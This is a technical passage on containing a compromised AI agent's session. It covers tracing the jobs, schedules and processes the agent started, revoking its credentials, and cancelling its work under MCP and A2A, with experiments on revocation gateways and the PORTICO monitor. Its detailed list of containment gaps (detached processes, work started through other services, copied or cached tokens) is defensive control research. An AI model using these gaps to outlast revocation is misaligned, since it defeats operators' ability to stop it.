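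Operating systems, clusters, workflow engines and clouds all have ways of grouping work by its origin. These methods are useful because they usually don't depend on the agent's cooperation. Each has gaps, most of which arise when the agent asks another program to start the work.

#### Processes on one machine

On Linux, a *control group* is a set of processes that the kernel tracks together. A new process joins its parent's group and stays there even if the parent exits or the process detaches from the terminal. If the builder had started the session in its own control group, F would still be in it at 14:00:00. The operator could list the group's processes and, on Linux 5.14 or later, kill every process in the group and its subgroups by writing to the file `cgroup.kill`. This also kills any processes created in the group while the kill is under way.

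A process with enough privilege can move itself to another control group, so the agent should not run as an unrestricted administrator. The agent can also start processes outside the session's group without that privilege. If it uses a container service to start a container, or the system's scheduler to run a command later, that service creates the new process in its own part of the hierarchy, outside the session's group. Control groups also cover only processes on the same machine.

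Windows has *job objects*, which work similarly. When a process in a job creates another through the usual system call, the new process joins the job, and neither can leave afterwards. An operator can terminate the whole job at once. The builder can also configure Windows to kill all of a job's processes when the last reference to the job closes, so they do not outlive the program supervising the agent.

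Some jobs have a setting that lets a new process start outside the job, and the builder should leave it off. Processes created through Windows Management Instrumentation, a built-in administration service, do not join the caller's job. The Linux container service leaves the same gap, because in both cases another program creates the process on the agent's behalf.

#### Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs containers across many machines. Each object in it, such as a job or a running group of containers, can have *owner references* that name the objects it belongs to. When someone deletes an owner, Kubernetes normally deletes the objects that belong to it as well. A builder could create one object to represent the session and make it the owner of every job the agent starts. Deleting that object would then start the removal of all those jobs.

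Kubernetes automatically sets owner references on objects that its own controllers create, such as the jobs a scheduled job produces. It does not set them when a program requests a job directly, so a script that the agent wrote could create a job with no owner. An owner that belongs to a namespace, a named division of the cluster, can only own objects in the same namespace. Someone deleting an owner can choose to keep the objects it owns, and an object with two owners remains until both are deleted.

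That last rule resembles the second grants discussed above, but an owner reference is not an authorization. A job with two owners survives the deletion of one even if the other has no authority over it. In the default mode, the request to delete an owner returns before Kubernetes has removed the dependents, so a successful request does not mean that they have stopped. Deleting the owner also does not affect anything that a container created outside the cluster, such as a job at a cloud provider.

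#### Workflow engines

A workflow engine runs a long process as a series of steps and saves its progress so that it can resume after a failure. In Temporal, one such engine, a workflow can start *child workflows*, each with a *parent-close policy* that determines what happens to the child when its parent closes. By default, Temporal terminates the child. The developer can instead have Temporal request the child's cancellation, which gives it a chance to clean up, or abandon the child, which lets it continue.

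A child with the abandon setting is meant to keep running after its parent closes. The developer may have chosen this for a good reason, such as letting a long report finish, but an operator who closes the parent after a compromise will not stop the report. The start record should therefore include the policy.

The relationship also applies only to work that a workflow starts as a child. Ordinary steps in Temporal, called activities, can run code that contacts any service. If an activity starts a cloud job, or starts another workflow through Temporal's ordinary client, that job or workflow is not a child and the policy does not apply to it. Terminating a child workflow also does not immediately stop code that a worker is already running for it.

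#### Cloud resources

Cloud providers let customers attach tags or labels to resources, so a builder can tag every job with the session that started it. For most resources, a tag only makes the resource easier to find. Deleting the session's record elsewhere doesn't affect the tagged jobs, so the operator has to search for the tag and stop each job.

Google Cloud lets callers label a BigQuery job when they submit it, but nobody can add or change a label after that. An operator who discovers an unlabelled job at 14:00:00 therefore cannot label it. The label has to be in the original request, and the wrapper should preferably insert it, since an agent could leave it out or copy another session's label.

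A job's labels do not generally pass to the resources it creates. If C starts three more machines, they may appear in the provider's list with nothing linking them to the session. Where the provider allows it, the builder can reduce the problem by configuring C's credential so that it can create only resources with the right tag.

### Schedules and their owners

A schedule often runs under the identity of a person or a service account. If an administrator removes that identity, whether D stops depends on the platform.

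GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* sets out the rules for scheduled workflows, which are automated jobs that run at set times from a code repository. GitHub associates each one with a user, its *actor*. Whether the schedule keeps running depends on the status of the actor's account, not on the actor's membership of an organisation, so removing the actor from the organisation does not normally stop it. Some enterprises use managed accounts, which the company's central login system creates and disables. In those enterprises, the schedule stops if the login system deactivates the actor's account, but continues if an administrator has only removed the actor from one organisation within the enterprise.

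| What the administrator does | What happens to the GitHub schedule |
|---|---|
| Removes an ordinary user from the organisation | Continues |
| Removes a managed user from one organisation in the enterprise | Continues |
| Deactivates a managed user through the central login system | Stops |

Other build services stop a schedule once its user has left the organisation, and let an administrator assign it to a system identity instead. Reassigning the schedule keeps a company's nightly builds running when an employee leaves, but removing a person then no longer stops it.

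The actor can change too. On GitHub, a user who changes a repository's default branch becomes the actor for its scheduled workflows. If someone with write access commits a new time for a deactivated schedule, GitHub reactivates it under that person's name. If the agent created a schedule under its own account and a colleague later changed the default branch, a search for schedules belonging to the agent's account would miss it, and deactivating the account would not stop it. The start record should keep both the original session and the identity under which the schedule currently runs.

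New GitHub schedules are also hard to notice. A schedule is a few lines in a workflow file, and it becomes active when the file reaches the default branch. An agent with permission to write code can create one without calling a scheduling tool. The wrapper would record a file change, or a request to merge one. An entry like D's would require the wrapper to inspect changes to workflow files, or the builder to list the repository's schedules separately.

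Deactivating the agent's account would probably have no effect on D, because the job uses a stored API key. Removing the schedule would stop the job but leave any other copies of the key usable.

### Searching for unrecorded work

Some work will have no record, because a call bypassed the wrapper or a job started something on its own. The operator can look for it in *audit logs*, the histories that services keep of who requested what. A search might go as follows:

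1. From the start records, list every account, credential and key that the session used, including those that its jobs received.
2. Search each service's log for anything those identities created, from the start of the session to the present. The search should continue past 14:00:00, because C and F can start new work after the revocation.
3. Match each result to a start record by its operation key or service identifier.
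4. List what currently exists, including jobs, schedules, queues and processes, and match that in the same way. A job may be missing from the log but present in the list.
5. Investigate whatever remains. If it belongs to the session, write a record for it and then look for anything it started.

Operation keys make the third step much easier. One reason AWS gives for them, reproduced in annotations on Hypothesis, is that the key appears in CloudTrail, its audit log. AWS also attaches the key to the machine the request created. An operator who has `op-C` can therefore search for that key even if the reply with the job's identifier never arrived.

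An operator needs another identifier to follow a call through several services. The payment service that handled the refund (A) may have logged only the tool server's credential, which many agents share. Model Context Protocol now specifies standard names for trace identifiers in tool calls, so that a call can be traced from the agent's program through the tool server to whatever the server contacts next. If the wrapper saves the trace identifier in the start record, an operator can use it to pick out this session's refund. This works only if every service passes the identifier on. F calls its service directly with a copied token and doesn't have to send a trace identifier.

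A log search can miss some of the session's work even when the credential isn't shared. If C obtained a second credential, later entries may appear under a name that is not on the operator's list, so the fifth step has to repeat the search. Many cloud logs omit high-volume operations, such as adding messages to a queue, unless the customer has turned that logging on. A search might then find the call that prepared the email (E) but not the 80 queued messages. Log entries can arrive late, and old ones expire, so a schedule that an agent created a year ago may have no creation entry left. A cloud log will not show F starting on the local machine, and another organisation may not share the log of a service it runs.

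The operator's own permissions also limit what they can see. In BigQuery, an operator with permission to list all of a project's jobs can see that other users' jobs exist, but Google Cloud redacts their details. The operator may therefore be able to tell that something is running, but not whether the agent started it.

An unexplained job should therefore stay on the operator's list. Zhu and Wang classify work with missing or ambiguous provenance as unknown and do not count it as finished. They also require that a service with no way to list its work remain visible as an unresolved gap. For example, the logs might show no trace of D if the agent created it through a service that keeps no logs.

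## Closing off new work and revoking credentials

After a compromise, the operator has to prevent further effects from all six items. It may seem natural to begin by cancelling the jobs that are running, but whatever started those jobs can often start them again. A safer order is:

1. Raise the session's epoch and stop issuing authority under its grant.
2. Disable schedules, retries and anything else that starts work.
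3. Revoke the credentials that the session and its jobs already hold.
4. Cancel the work that is still running.

Each step prevents new entries from being added to the list that the operator works through next. After the issuer stops creating credentials under the grant, the operator can revoke the existing ones without more appearing. Similarly, the operator can cancel jobs without having them start again if everything that could restart them has already been blocked.

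### What goes wrong when cancellation comes first

Suppose the operator starts by killing the container for the cloud job (C). Machines fail often enough that many batch services treat a dead container as an accident and run the job again. That leaves the operator worse off than before, because the new attempt gets a new credential, which may last well beyond 14:45, and possibly a new identifier that does not match the start record.

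Kubernetes does this by design. If someone deletes a job's running containers but not the job itself, the job's controller creates replacements. A service manager on a single machine can likewise restart a process like F. Many message queues return a message to the queue if the worker handling it dies before confirming that the work is done, so killing the mail worker could send some of the 80 messages to another worker.

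A parent can also restart a cancelled job. If a workflow started C and is waiting for its result, it may treat the cancellation as a failure and submit the job again. The operator should use the parent field in the start records to find the topmost piece of work and stop it from creating more work before dealing with its children.

When cancellation comes last, jobs keep running in the meantime, and a job without a working credential can't delete its temporary files or release a database lock. When a session ends routinely, it may be better to let the job clean up first, but after a compromise, the operator has little reason to trust its cleanup. If a job's effect is seconds away, a colleague can send a cancellation request immediately, as long as someone checks for restarts after the first three steps are complete.

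### Stopping new authority

The operator has to raise the epoch and stop issuing credentials at the same moment. In Python-like form:

```
def close_grant(session):
    with database.lock(session) as grant:
        grant.active = False
        grant.epoch += 1                # from n to n + 1

def issue_token(session, scope):
    with database.lock(session) as grant:
        if not grant.active:
            raise Revoked()
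        token = sign(session, grant.epoch, scope)
        database.save_issued(token.id)
        return token
```

Both functions lock the same database entry, so they cannot run at the same time for one session. If `issue_token` gets the lock first, the token carries epoch *n* and appears in the list of tokens to revoke. If `close_grant` gets it first, the agent receives no token. Without the lock, the issuer could create a token after the epoch goes up but before issuing stops. That token would carry *n* + 1 and look as if it belonged to a later grant.

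The same refusal has to cover renewals, delegations to other agents and new requests for the old authority. Otherwise, a compromised agent could ask for its access back right after losing it. In PORTICO, the coding-agent monitor from *Lingering Authority*, a request from the model cannot reopen a closed grant. Only a new event from a trusted source can, such as a person's approval or the workflow software moving to a new phase. If the model writes that a new phase has begun, PORTICO logs the text but changes nothing.

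PORTICO's handles are narrow as well as temporary. In one example task, an agent has to pass a new timeout setting from one file of a program to another. The agent starts with access to the first file only. When it asks for the second, PORTICO issues handles for reading and writing that file, tied to the current epoch, and withdraws them once the tests pass. The file's name is still in the agent's conversation, but the agent cannot use it to open the file.

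The ten reuse attempts that PORTICO rejected were attempts to reread a file. Santos-Grueiro also tested whether old handles could still change things. In six scripted cases, a program obtained a handle, wrote to a file and tried to write again after the grant had closed. PORTICO blocked all six late writes, and the comparison system, which never withdrew a grant, carried out all six. The results were the same in two further sets of six cases, one scripted and the other run by the coding model Qwen3-Coder 30B. Each of these two sets had two file writes, two changes to version-control data and two network requests. Both systems allowed every use before closure, so PORTICO was not simply blocking everything.

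When a grant closes, PORTICO stops offering the handle to the model and rejects it if the model presents it anyway. The rejection prevents the effect. Santos-Grueiro also ran a version that kept showing the model a broad range of actions but rejected closed handles, and it too carried out none of the late effects. The evidence is mixed on whether hiding the options reduces forbidden attempts. In one group of tasks, PORTICO blocked 67 attempts and the broader version blocked 84. In another, PORTICO blocked 48 and the broader version blocked 39.

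The comparison system differed only in that it did not revoke, so the difference in results was almost guaranteed. The tests are more useful as a check that one mechanism works for files, version control and network requests. They cover only calls that pass through the monitor, so they don't test a copied token like F's. Santos-Grueiro also found that, in a set of 42 runs on real code repositories, the agent completed the task in 31 with PORTICO and in all 42 without revocation. Some grants had closed too early, and some agents never asked for a new one.

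#### CrowdStrike's kill switch

An operator can also stop new work by cutting the agent off from its language model. CrowdStrike, a security company, released AI Kill Switch on November 3, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), it uses a gateway, either CrowdStrike's own or another company's, to block an agent's access to its models. Without a model, the agent cannot choose another action, even one that uses a tool outside the membrane. An agent that can reach a model another way, such as through a copy running on its own machine, could continue working.

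The CrowdStrike press release quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) promises more, saying that a defender can terminate an agent where it runs, prevent it from launching again and cut off its access to the company network. But EconoTimes reports that CrowdStrike is still developing controls for endpoints (the computers on which agents run), cloud environments, identities, online applications and browsers. The company says that termination on endpoints is coming soon but has given no date. On its blog, CrowdStrike (2026) describes the product release more modestly, as quick control over model access and a foundation for coordinated containment. Anyone relying on the switch should test what the installed version stops.

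In the example, the switch as released would leave all six items running, since none of them needs the agent's model to continue. Apeksha Kaushik, a Gartner analyst whom Slashdot also quotes, calls a kill switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button", but it may not stop work that has already left the agent.

### Schedules and retries

At 14:01 the operator deletes the nightly job (D) and also replaces its key, because deleting the job would not remove other copies of the key. Replacing the key alone might not stop the job. Many schedulers fetch a key by name from a shared store when a run begins, so at 02:00 the scheduler could fetch the new key and run the job as usual.

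The operator also has to disable the old key. Creating a new key often does not invalidate the old one, because many services allow two valid keys at once so that customers can switch without interruption. If other programs use the old key, they need the new one first or they will fail. Disabling the account that owns the schedule does not reliably stop the schedule, because some platforms keep running one after its owner has left.

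Pausing schedule D instead of deleting it would preserve the evidence, but somebody might later resume the schedule. In Kubernetes, resuming a paused schedule can immediately start a run it missed, unless the schedule sets a deadline for late starts. Saving a copy of D and then deleting the original keeps the evidence and avoids this risk.

The client library, the tool server, the batch service and the parent workflow may each have their own retry setting, and setting the batch service's retries to zero does not change the parent workflow's setting. Some work also starts in response to events, such as a file arriving in a folder. The operator needs to disable those triggers too, because a job that is still running could create the file.

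If a program starts a task when the agent's signal stops, like the one Lu describes, the operator has to disable it before 14:00:00 or while it is still waiting to start the task. The operator can do this only if the program has already been found in the start records or through an earlier search.

### Why a revoked credential may still work

To revoke C's and F's credentials before they expire, the operator has to get every service that accepts them to start refusing them.

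Many access tokens contain an expiry time and a digital signature, which some services check without contacting the issuer. This makes calls faster, but these checks don't detect a revocation recorded only at the issuer. The service will accept a revoked token until it expires unless it also checks the epoch or a list of revoked tokens.

Services that do check whether a token is still valid often reuse the result for a while. If a gateway checked F's token at 13:59 and keeps results for five minutes, it will accept the token until 14:04. An open connection can last even longer, because many databases check a password only when a program connects. A program that connected at 13:50 can continue after someone changes the password, so the operator must also close the connection.

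C may also have used its credential to obtain a second one, and a service that accepts the second may never check whether the first is still valid. Such exchanges can add to the list of credentials even after the session's own issuer has stopped issuing them, so the operator has to block the exchanges at whichever service performs them.

#### Revoking a role session on AWS

AWS gives programs temporary credentials for a *role*, a named set of permissions. Suppose C runs under such a role. AWS documents a procedure in which an administrator opens the role in the management console and chooses to revoke its active sessions. AWS then attaches this policy to the role:

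```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "DateLessThan": {"aws:TokenIssueTime": "<cut-off time>"}
    }
  }]
}
```

The credential itself, including its expiry time, does not change. AWS checks the role's policies on every request, and the new policy denies every action to credentials issued before the cut-off. The console sets the cut-off about 30 seconds in the future so that the policy also covers credentials issued while it is still spreading through AWS's systems.

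The policy checks when a credential was issued, so it does not affect one issued after the cut-off. If C can renew its credential, it will soon have one that works. The administrator therefore has to stop renewals first by changing the role's trust policy, which determines who can obtain credentials for the role.

The denial also applies to anyone else who was using the role before the cut-off, including other agents' jobs. Those jobs can normally recover by getting new credentials, unless the administrator has closed the role to them. A builder can avoid affecting other jobs by giving each session its own role, and AWS documents narrower policies that match a single session. If C has used its role to obtain credentials for a second role, AWS checks the second role's policies, so the administrator has to repeat the procedure there. The policy also does not stop a machine that C has already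 started.

### How long the exposure lasts

A revoked credential remains usable until it expires or until the services enforce the revocation, whichever comes first:

```
exposure  =  min(expiry, enforcement)  −  revocation

C:  min(14:45, 14:02) − 14:00  =  2 minutes    (instead of 45)
F:  min(14:30, 14:02) − 14:00  =  2 minutes    (instead of 30)
```

Enforcement here means the moment the last service that accepts the credential starts refusing it. If nine gateways refuse F's token at 14:02 and a tenth never receives the revocation, F's exposure is still 30 minutes. Any credential derived from C's or F's needs its own calculation, and the session's exposure is the longest of the results.

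A builder can shorten the exposure by making either time earlier. *Short expiry* makes each credential valid for a short, fixed time, after which the worker has to request another. A *renewable lease* has an end time that the issuer keeps extending while the grant is active. *Pushed revocation* sends every gateway an instruction to refuse the credential.

| Method | Longest exposure in normal operation | What a gateway does if updates cannot reach it | Main cost |
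|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | The credential's full life | Refuses the credential when it expires | Long jobs need a series of credentials |
| Renewable lease | The time left after the latest renewal | Refuses once the last renewal it received runs out, even for valid work | A failure of the renewal service stops valid work |
| Pushed revocation | The time to deliver and apply the message | Accepts the credential until it expires | Every gateway needs a working connection and has to confirm the change |

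Pushed revocation is usually fastest, but its worst case is set by the credential's expiry, so it makes sense to combine it with a lease. With a five-minute lease and a push that normally takes two minutes, the exposure would be at most two minutes when the message arrives and five when it does not. The five-minute limit depends on the gateway's clock being right. If the clock is three minutes slow, the gateway will accept the credential for three minutes too long.

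Gateways can also poll, fetching revocations at intervals. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu and colleagues compared push and polling in a simulation of 1,000 gateways. When the simulation withheld messages from 20% of the gateways, a push system with an independent repair route let through 0.88 calls per gateway after revocation, against 50.5 for polling a log. But the repair route added message traffic. With half the gateways cut off, the push system needed 9.5 messages per gateway, above the limit of 8.1 that the researchers had set beforehand, while polling needed 6.0.

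A second delivery route helps only if it can detect that a revocation is missing. In tests with Keycloak, an open-source identity server, both push and polling could deliver a revocation to the gateways. But once a relay acknowledged a pushed message, Keycloak treated it as delivered and stopped holding it for polling. If the relay then failed to pass the message on, polling Keycloak would not have recovered it. Liu and colleagues suggest keeping a revocation pending until the gateways themselves confirm it.

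### Confirming that the gateways have stopped

An operator who records 14:02 as the time of enforcement needs evidence for that time. Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages, labelled C0 to C5 (unrelated to the cloud job C).

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has stored a signed message in its queue |
| C2 | The relay has acknowledged the message |
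| C3 | The relay has verified and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has stored the refusal and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No protected effect has committed through any gateway during a stated period |

They count a revocation as complete only if C0, C4 and C5 all hold. C1 to C3 show progress, but no combination of C0 to C3 is sufficient. Two revocations can have identical records up to C3 but end differently. In one, every gateway applies the refusal. In the other, a relay fails to reach one gateway, which then lets a payment through. A program that reads only the records up to C3 must give the same answer in both cases, so if it reports completion, it can be wrong.

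The experiment with eight gateways and two relays tested whether this happens on real machines. Liu and colleagues rented 16 machines from AWS, all in one region, and spread the gateways over three zones. The other eight machines ran Keycloak, its database, the two relays, a file service, a database service, a program that sent the calls and a program that introduced the fault.

The calls came in a fixed set of 225, each of which would create either one file or one database row if a gateway let it through. The researchers counted the files and rows at the services, so they did not have to trust the gateways' replies. Each round had three phases, and in each phase they ended a Keycloak session and then sent all 225 calls:

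- In normal operation, both relays passed the revocation to their gateways.
- In the fault phase, a firewall rule blocked only the traffic from the second relay to its four gateways.
- In the recovery phase, the researchers removed the rule and waited for the missing receipts.

The experiment ran for 30 rounds, then for 30 more on a newly built second set of 16 machines. The gateways refused every call in normal operation and after recovery. In every fault phase, all 112 calls assigned to the isolated gateways took effect, creating 56 files and 56 database rows, although the second relay had acknowledged and stored the revocation. The four healthy gateways refused the other 113 calls. Only the link between the relay and the gateways had changed, so the failure must have occurred after the relay stored the revocation and before the gateways could enforce it.

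All 60 rounds gave the same result because the researchers had assigned the same 112 calls to the isolated gateways in advance. They also got this result with a different policy engine, OPA, though only on a single machine. The OPA test is more informative because it makes a defect in their own gateway code an unlikely explanation.

#### The test with a live agent

Liu and colleagues tested how an agent reacts to refusal, which a fixed list of calls cannot show. They gave ten file and database tasks to an existing benchmark agent running GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. After the agent's first tool call finished, but before it saw the result, the test software ended the Keycloak session and waited for the relays to receive the revocation. The agent could then retry, change its plan, use another tool or stop. They ran each task twice under each condition.

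| Condition | Runs with later calls | Later calls | Calls allowed | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation enforced at the gateways | 17 of 20 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Revocation stored but not passed on | 18 of 20 | 344 | 344 | 145 |

When the gateways refused its calls, the agent usually gave up after one or two more. When the gateways let its calls through, it kept working and made changes in 16 of the 20 runs. The 145 effects were 66 file changes and 79 database changes. The other calls changed nothing.

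The totals do not measure a rate of harm, because the agent chose different actions depending on what happened. It was also bad at the tasks, passing the benchmark's check in only 4 of 60 runs, including the runs without a revocation. A more capable agent might respond to refusal by looking for another route, and this test was unlikely to reveal that. The test does show that an ordinary agent can keep causing effects after every component up to the relay has correctly reported success.

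#### What counts as evidence of enforcement

Liu and colleagues also built a monitor that collects the receipts and effects. It reports each revocation as complete, partially enforced, violated or impossible to determine. A late receipt cannot remove a violation from the record, because the effect has already happened.

They compared the full monitor with simpler rules on eight test cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. A rule that treated storage at the relay as completion classified all eight as complete. A rule that required a receipt from every gateway classified six as complete. It failed in cases where a gateway had allowed an effect before applying the refusal, evidence about effects was missing, or the observation period had not ended. The full monitor classified all eight correctly, but the researchers wrote both the cases and the expected answers.

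The monitor's verdict covers only the gateways, calls and period that someone has listed. An unlisted gateway could still accept the token, and a listed one could accept it for a call that nobody tried. The study also used one version of Keycloak, whose feature for sending these messages was experimental. The researchers wrote the software that linked Keycloak's sessions to the agent's authority themselves.

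In the example, the operator should list every service that accepts C's or F's credential and get a receipt from each. A harmless trial request with each credential, such as reading a test file, would provide further evidence. If a service does not confirm, the operator should estimate the exposure using the original expiry time for that service, 14:45 or 14:30.

Every service has confirmed the revocation, so neither credential works from 14:02. F is still running but can no longer use its token to access the outside service. C keeps computing on data it has already loaded, on machines the company is paying for. The refund, the export and the queued email also continue, because the tool server, payment service and mail worker use their own credentials, which other sessions also need.

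## Cancelling running tool calls and tasks

By 14:02 the operator has closed the grant, deleted the nightly job (D) and disabled the credentials of the cloud job (C) and the detached process (F), but some programs are still running. To stop them, the operator has to send a *cancellation*, a request to stop that the worker may not act on.

Some cancellations should start before 14:02. The customer export (B) is copying the customer table, and no later action can undo a disclosure. F can use its copied token until the last service refuses it. A colleague starts on B and F right after 14:00:00, while the operator works through the credentials. Cancelling C has to wait, because its provider might restart it with a new credential.

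### How the signal reaches the work

A stop signal usually follows the path that the work took, from the session to its calls and from each call to the tasks it started:

1. The operator's program looks up the session's unfinished work in the start records and sends each piece a stop signal.
2. Each piece of work passes the signal on to its own child tasks.
3. Each worker checks for the signal at *safe points*, where it can stop without damaging data, and exits.
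4. The operator's program waits for a *grace period*, a fixed time in which workers can finish a step and clean up.
5. It then forcibly terminates whatever is still running, if the platform allows that.

NVIDIA's *Request Cancellation Architecture* describes the second step in Dynamo, the company's software for spreading language model requests over several workers. Each request has a *context*, an object that stores whether anyone has cancelled it. When a worker passes part of a request on, its code can link the new context to the original one, so that cancelling the original also cancels every context linked to it.

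On the worker's side, the code needs little more than a check inside a loop:

```
def export_table(table, signal):
    file = open_new_file()
    for batch in table.batches():
        if signal.is_set():          # safe point
            return "cancelled"
        file.write(batch)
    return "completed"
```

The worker cannot react between checks, which limits how fast it can stop:

```
time to stop  ≤  delivery  +  longest gap between checks  +  cleanup
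```

If the signal takes one second to arrive, the worker checks for it every 30 seconds and cleanup takes five seconds, the worker stops within 36 seconds. Forced termination after a ten-second grace period would reduce that limit to about 11 seconds. Smaller batches also shorten the delay, and an extra check adds almost no overhead. The worker should check immediately before any step that causes an effect, but a signal that arrives just after the check is too late to prevent that effect.

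A worker may never reach a safe point, for example if it hangs in a long tool call. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*, a guide to the agent framework Eino, therefore recommends combining safe points with a timeout, after which Eino cancels immediately. Eino reports to the caller whether the agent stopped at a safe point, hit the timeout or had already finished. That result is worth adding to the start record, because an agent interrupted mid-step is more likely to have left something half done.

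Eino can stop an agent at a safe point, either after the model's current reply or after all current tool calls have finished. Waiting for the tool calls suits a routine end of session because it lets the tools complete their effects. After a compromise, immediate cancellation is better because the operator wants to prevent those effects.

Whether running work can be forcibly stopped depends on who controls the machine. An operating system can kill a process, along with its children if the builder has grouped them, and a cloud provider can terminate a job. But nobody outside a payment company can kill a request running on its servers. Even on the operator's own machine, software usually cannot kill one thread safely without ending the whole process.

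### Where the chain breaks

Threads are a common reason that a cancellation signal fails. Much agent software in Python is *asynchronous*, meaning that a function pauses whenever it waits for something, so that other functions can run. The runtime can cancel such a function by raising an error where it has paused. A blocking function has no such pauses, so frameworks run it on a separate worker thread while an asynchronous function waits for the result. Cancellation ends the waiting function and the caller sees a cancelled call, but the thread keeps running and may send the payment a second later.

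Code can also receive the signal and discard it. In Python, cancellation arrives as an error, and a program that retries after every error will treat it as one more failure:

```
while True:
    try:
        return await send_refund()
    except BaseException:      # also catches the cancellation
        continue               # and tries again
```

A function may catch the cancellation error to clean up, but should then raise it again. In one public bug report that Khan collected, a LangGraph workflow nested inside another does not stop when this error reaches it.

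Child tasks don't receive the cancellation signal unless they are linked to their parent. In Dynamo, passing on the context is optional. Eino's cancel function reaches only the top agent by default, and a developer has to switch on recursion to include agents that the top agent has called as tools. CloudWeGo's guide advises leaving recursion off when in doubt. That may suit a user who has changed their mind about one request, but someone revoking a whole session should switch it on.

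A tool may also have no way to receive the signal. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*, a guide to the official Ruby library for MCP servers, explains that a tool can access the signal only if its code is written to receive the request's context. The library never forcibly ends a tool's code, so a tool without that access runs to the end. If the server has detected the cancellation, it then discards the tool's response, so the caller doesn't see the completed work.

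These failures make cancellation counts unreliable. NVIDIA notes that Dynamo's count records the cancellation signals its workers received, not the requests they stopped. A dashboard could show 100 cancellations while all 100 requests continue.

Finally, cancelled work can resume later. A developer can configure Eino to save a checkpoint when an agent stops. The next run with the same checkpoint identifier resumes from there, including any messages the agent had not yet processed. This is useful after a crash, but it could revive a revoked session. Eino has an option to stop without saving a checkpoint. It also tries to delete the checkpoint that the current run started from, but this works only if the storage supports deletion, so the operator should also check the storage.

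### Cancelling a request in MCP

*Cancellation* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol's July specification, defines two ways to cancel a request. Over HTTP, the client closes the response stream, and the server must treat the disconnection as a cancellation. If the server is a local program that communicates through standard input and output, no request has its own stream, so the client sends a notice containing the request's identifier and, optionally, a reason.

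When a server receives a cancellation notice, it should stop the work, free its resources and send no response. It may ignore the notice if it does not recognise the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel it. The server does not acknowledge the notice, so the client cannot tell whether it stopped the work or ignored the notice.

Under the rules for HTTP, when an operator shuts down the agent's program, all its response streams close, which cancels every MCP request that has not yet returned. A network failure has the same effect.

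The effect of a disconnection depends on the library and its mode. In stateless mode, the official C# library for Model Context Protocol (MCP) ties the cancellation signal to the HTTP request, so a disconnection cancels the tool's code. In stateful mode, the signal lasts as long as the protocol session, so losing one connection need not trigger it. Older client code can also fail to cancel a request when it sends the cancellation notice as a separate HTTP message. According to the Ruby guide, that notice cannot reach a request made under the new rules, because no session connects the two.

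A client that closes the stream also loses the reply. An operator who wants to know whether the $480 refund (A) went through might prefer to keep the stream open, but then loses the chance to stop the tool server before it contacts the payment service. After a compromise, closing the stream is usually better, provided that someone can ask the payment service about the refund later. With a local server, the client can send the notice and keep listening. The specification advises the client to ignore any response that still arrives, but for a revocation, the wrapper should save that response in the start record.

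When a request times out, the client uses the same signals, closing the stream or sending the notice, and the server may still fail to stop. The specification recommends a timeout for every request and lets the client restart the clock whenever the server reports progress. The client should still enforce a maximum, because a faulty server could otherwise keep a request open indefinitely by reporting progress.

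A call that is waiting for a person to respond is easier to stop. In the July version of the Model Context Protocol, a server that needs a confirmation returns its question, and the client repeats the call with the answer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). After revocation, the wrapper refuses the repeated call. This does not undo anything the tool did before the server returned the question.

### Cancelling a task in MCP

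To cancel the export, the client has to send a `tasks/cancel` request with the task's identifier. Closing a stream does not cancel the export, because the call that created it has already returned. The specification forbids using the ordinary cancellation notice to cancel a task.

Under the Model Context Protocol, a server has to acknowledge a request to cancel a task but does not have to stop the work. The protocol describes the request as a signal of intent and lets the server decide "whether and when to honor it". After acknowledging the request, the server may still report the task as working, and the task may finish normally.

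The earlier version of Model Context Protocol, from November 2025, had a more misleading rule. A server had to mark a task as cancelled before replying to the request, and the task had to keep that status even if the work ran to completion. The status therefore showed only that the server had accepted a request to cancel. In the July version, the acknowledgement is empty, so an operator learns less from it, but the status can change later and show that a task finished before the cancellation took effect.

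The operator should therefore keep asking for the status, although the specification lets an ordinary client stop after sending the cancellation. Some statuses need careful reading:

- *Completed* includes tools that returned an error, so the tool may have done only part of its work.
- *Failed* may mean that the task's storage time ran out. A server may then mark the task as failed, which does not show that the work stopped.
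- *Input required* means that the task is waiting for an answer. Anyone with access to the task could supply one, and the work would continue.

MCP has no request that cancels everything a session started, so the operator must send one cancellation for each identifier in the start records. Over HTTP, each request must also repeat the identifier in a header so a load balancer can route the request to the machine that holds the task.

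### Cancelling a task in Agent2Agent

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets one agent delegate work to another, possibly at a different company. Its first stable version dates from March 2026, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026).

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires slightly more than MCP does. A server that receives a cancellation must try to stop the task, but success is "not guaranteed", because the task may have finished or may not support cancellation at that stage. The server returns the task's updated state instead of an empty acknowledgement. Cancelling a finished task produces an error. An operator who gets no reply can safely send the same cancellation again.

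A reply that the task cannot be found is ambiguous. The server may have deleted the task after it ended, but the specification also advises servers to give this reply when the task exists and the caller has no right to see it. An operator using a separate credential could therefore get this reply while the task is still running.

An A2A task does not depend on any one connection, so shutting down the agent's program leaves its A2A tasks running, even though it cancels the agent's open MCP requests over HTTP. An operator can find these tasks in A2A's task list, which can be filtered by conversation and status. The server returns only the tasks that the caller may see, 50 at a time by default, so the operator needs suitable access and has to fetch every page. The search should include tasks paused for input or authorization, since these can resume.

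The start record may also lack the identifier because, by default, the call that starts an A2A task does not return until the task has finished or paused. If the operator revokes the session before then, the wrapper may not have received an identifier yet. A builder can avoid this by setting `returnImmediately`, which makes the server reply as soon as it has created the task.

| | MCP request | MCP task | A2A task |
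|---|---|---|---|
| How to cancel it | Close the HTTP response stream, or send a notice to a local server | Send `tasks/cancel` with the identifier | Send a cancel request with the identifier |
| Reply | None | Empty acknowledgement | The task's updated state |
| Server's duty | Should stop, with exceptions | Must acknowledge | Must attempt to stop |
| Effect of losing the connection | Cancels the request over HTTP | Does not cancel the task | Does not cancel the task |
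| Can an operator list running work? | No | No | Yes, if the operator's credential gives access |

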